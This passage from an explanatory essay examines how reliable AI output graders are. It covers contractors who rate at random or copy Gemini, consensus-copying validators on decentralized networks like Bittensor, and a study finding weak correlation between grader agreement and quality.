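Not all employers discourage graders from consulting AI models. CWA quotes Andrew Lauzon, who graded Google's AI models through GlobalLogic, as saying that graders who did not know something were told to ask Google's model, Gemini, so that they could finish in five minutes. If many graders follow this instruction, their reports will share Gemini's mistakes, including mistakes in the answers they are supposed to correct.

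Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and disliked the work. The contractor either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. Golden questions could catch both habits if the contractor did not recognise them.

The reports are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often they happen. They rely on a handful of anonymous contractors, and dismissal figures include only the people who were caught.

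### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

Most records from networks and platforms show how well graders agree, because nobody has established which outputs were good. High agreement can mean that graders were careful, but also that they copied one another or relied on the same easily observed signal. On Bittensor, validators that did no grading typically agreed almost perfectly with the consensus. Theory predicts that jurors paid to side with the majority may likewise settle on votes unrelated to the case.

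*A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026), by the team behind Proof of Quality, tested whether agreement between graders is a sign of quality. Across 2,000 results, the correlation between agreement and estimated quality was −0.38, or about zero when the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores. The correlation was negative for answers to questions and weakly positive for summaries. One likely reason is that a grader marked good answers down, so the graders disagreed most about the answers that deserved high scores. The published draft leaves parts of the set-up unspecified, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

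The researchers could discover this only because they had reference answers. They acknowledge in *PoQ-Judge* (2026) that a live network generally has none, yet the best graders in their earlier simulations depended on them. They therefore trained new graders to work without reference answers, using scores from GPT-4o-mini as examples. On 300 new results, the best new grader's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with estimated quality. The correlation was 0.83 for answers to questions but only 0.20 for summaries.

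Tian and colleagues mainly blame the low figure on their estimate of quality, since a good summary may share few words with the reference. They may be right, but a grader that was bad at judging summaries would produce the same figure. Graders trained on one model's scores are also likely to share that model's preferences, so a network with many such graders could show high agreement whether or not they judge summaries well.

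Some networks could check their graders against real outcomes. Opentensor gives weather forecasting as an example of work whose quality becomes clear later, unlike writing summaries or generating images. On a forecasting subnet, researchers could compare validators' scores with the accuracy of each miner's forecasts, and see whether the validators who earned the most per token were also the best judges. Lui and Sun's study did not include this comparison. A good result would still be weak evidence about subnets where validators judge summaries, because validators there could agree by relying on a signal that is easy to check, and no later outcome would expose it.
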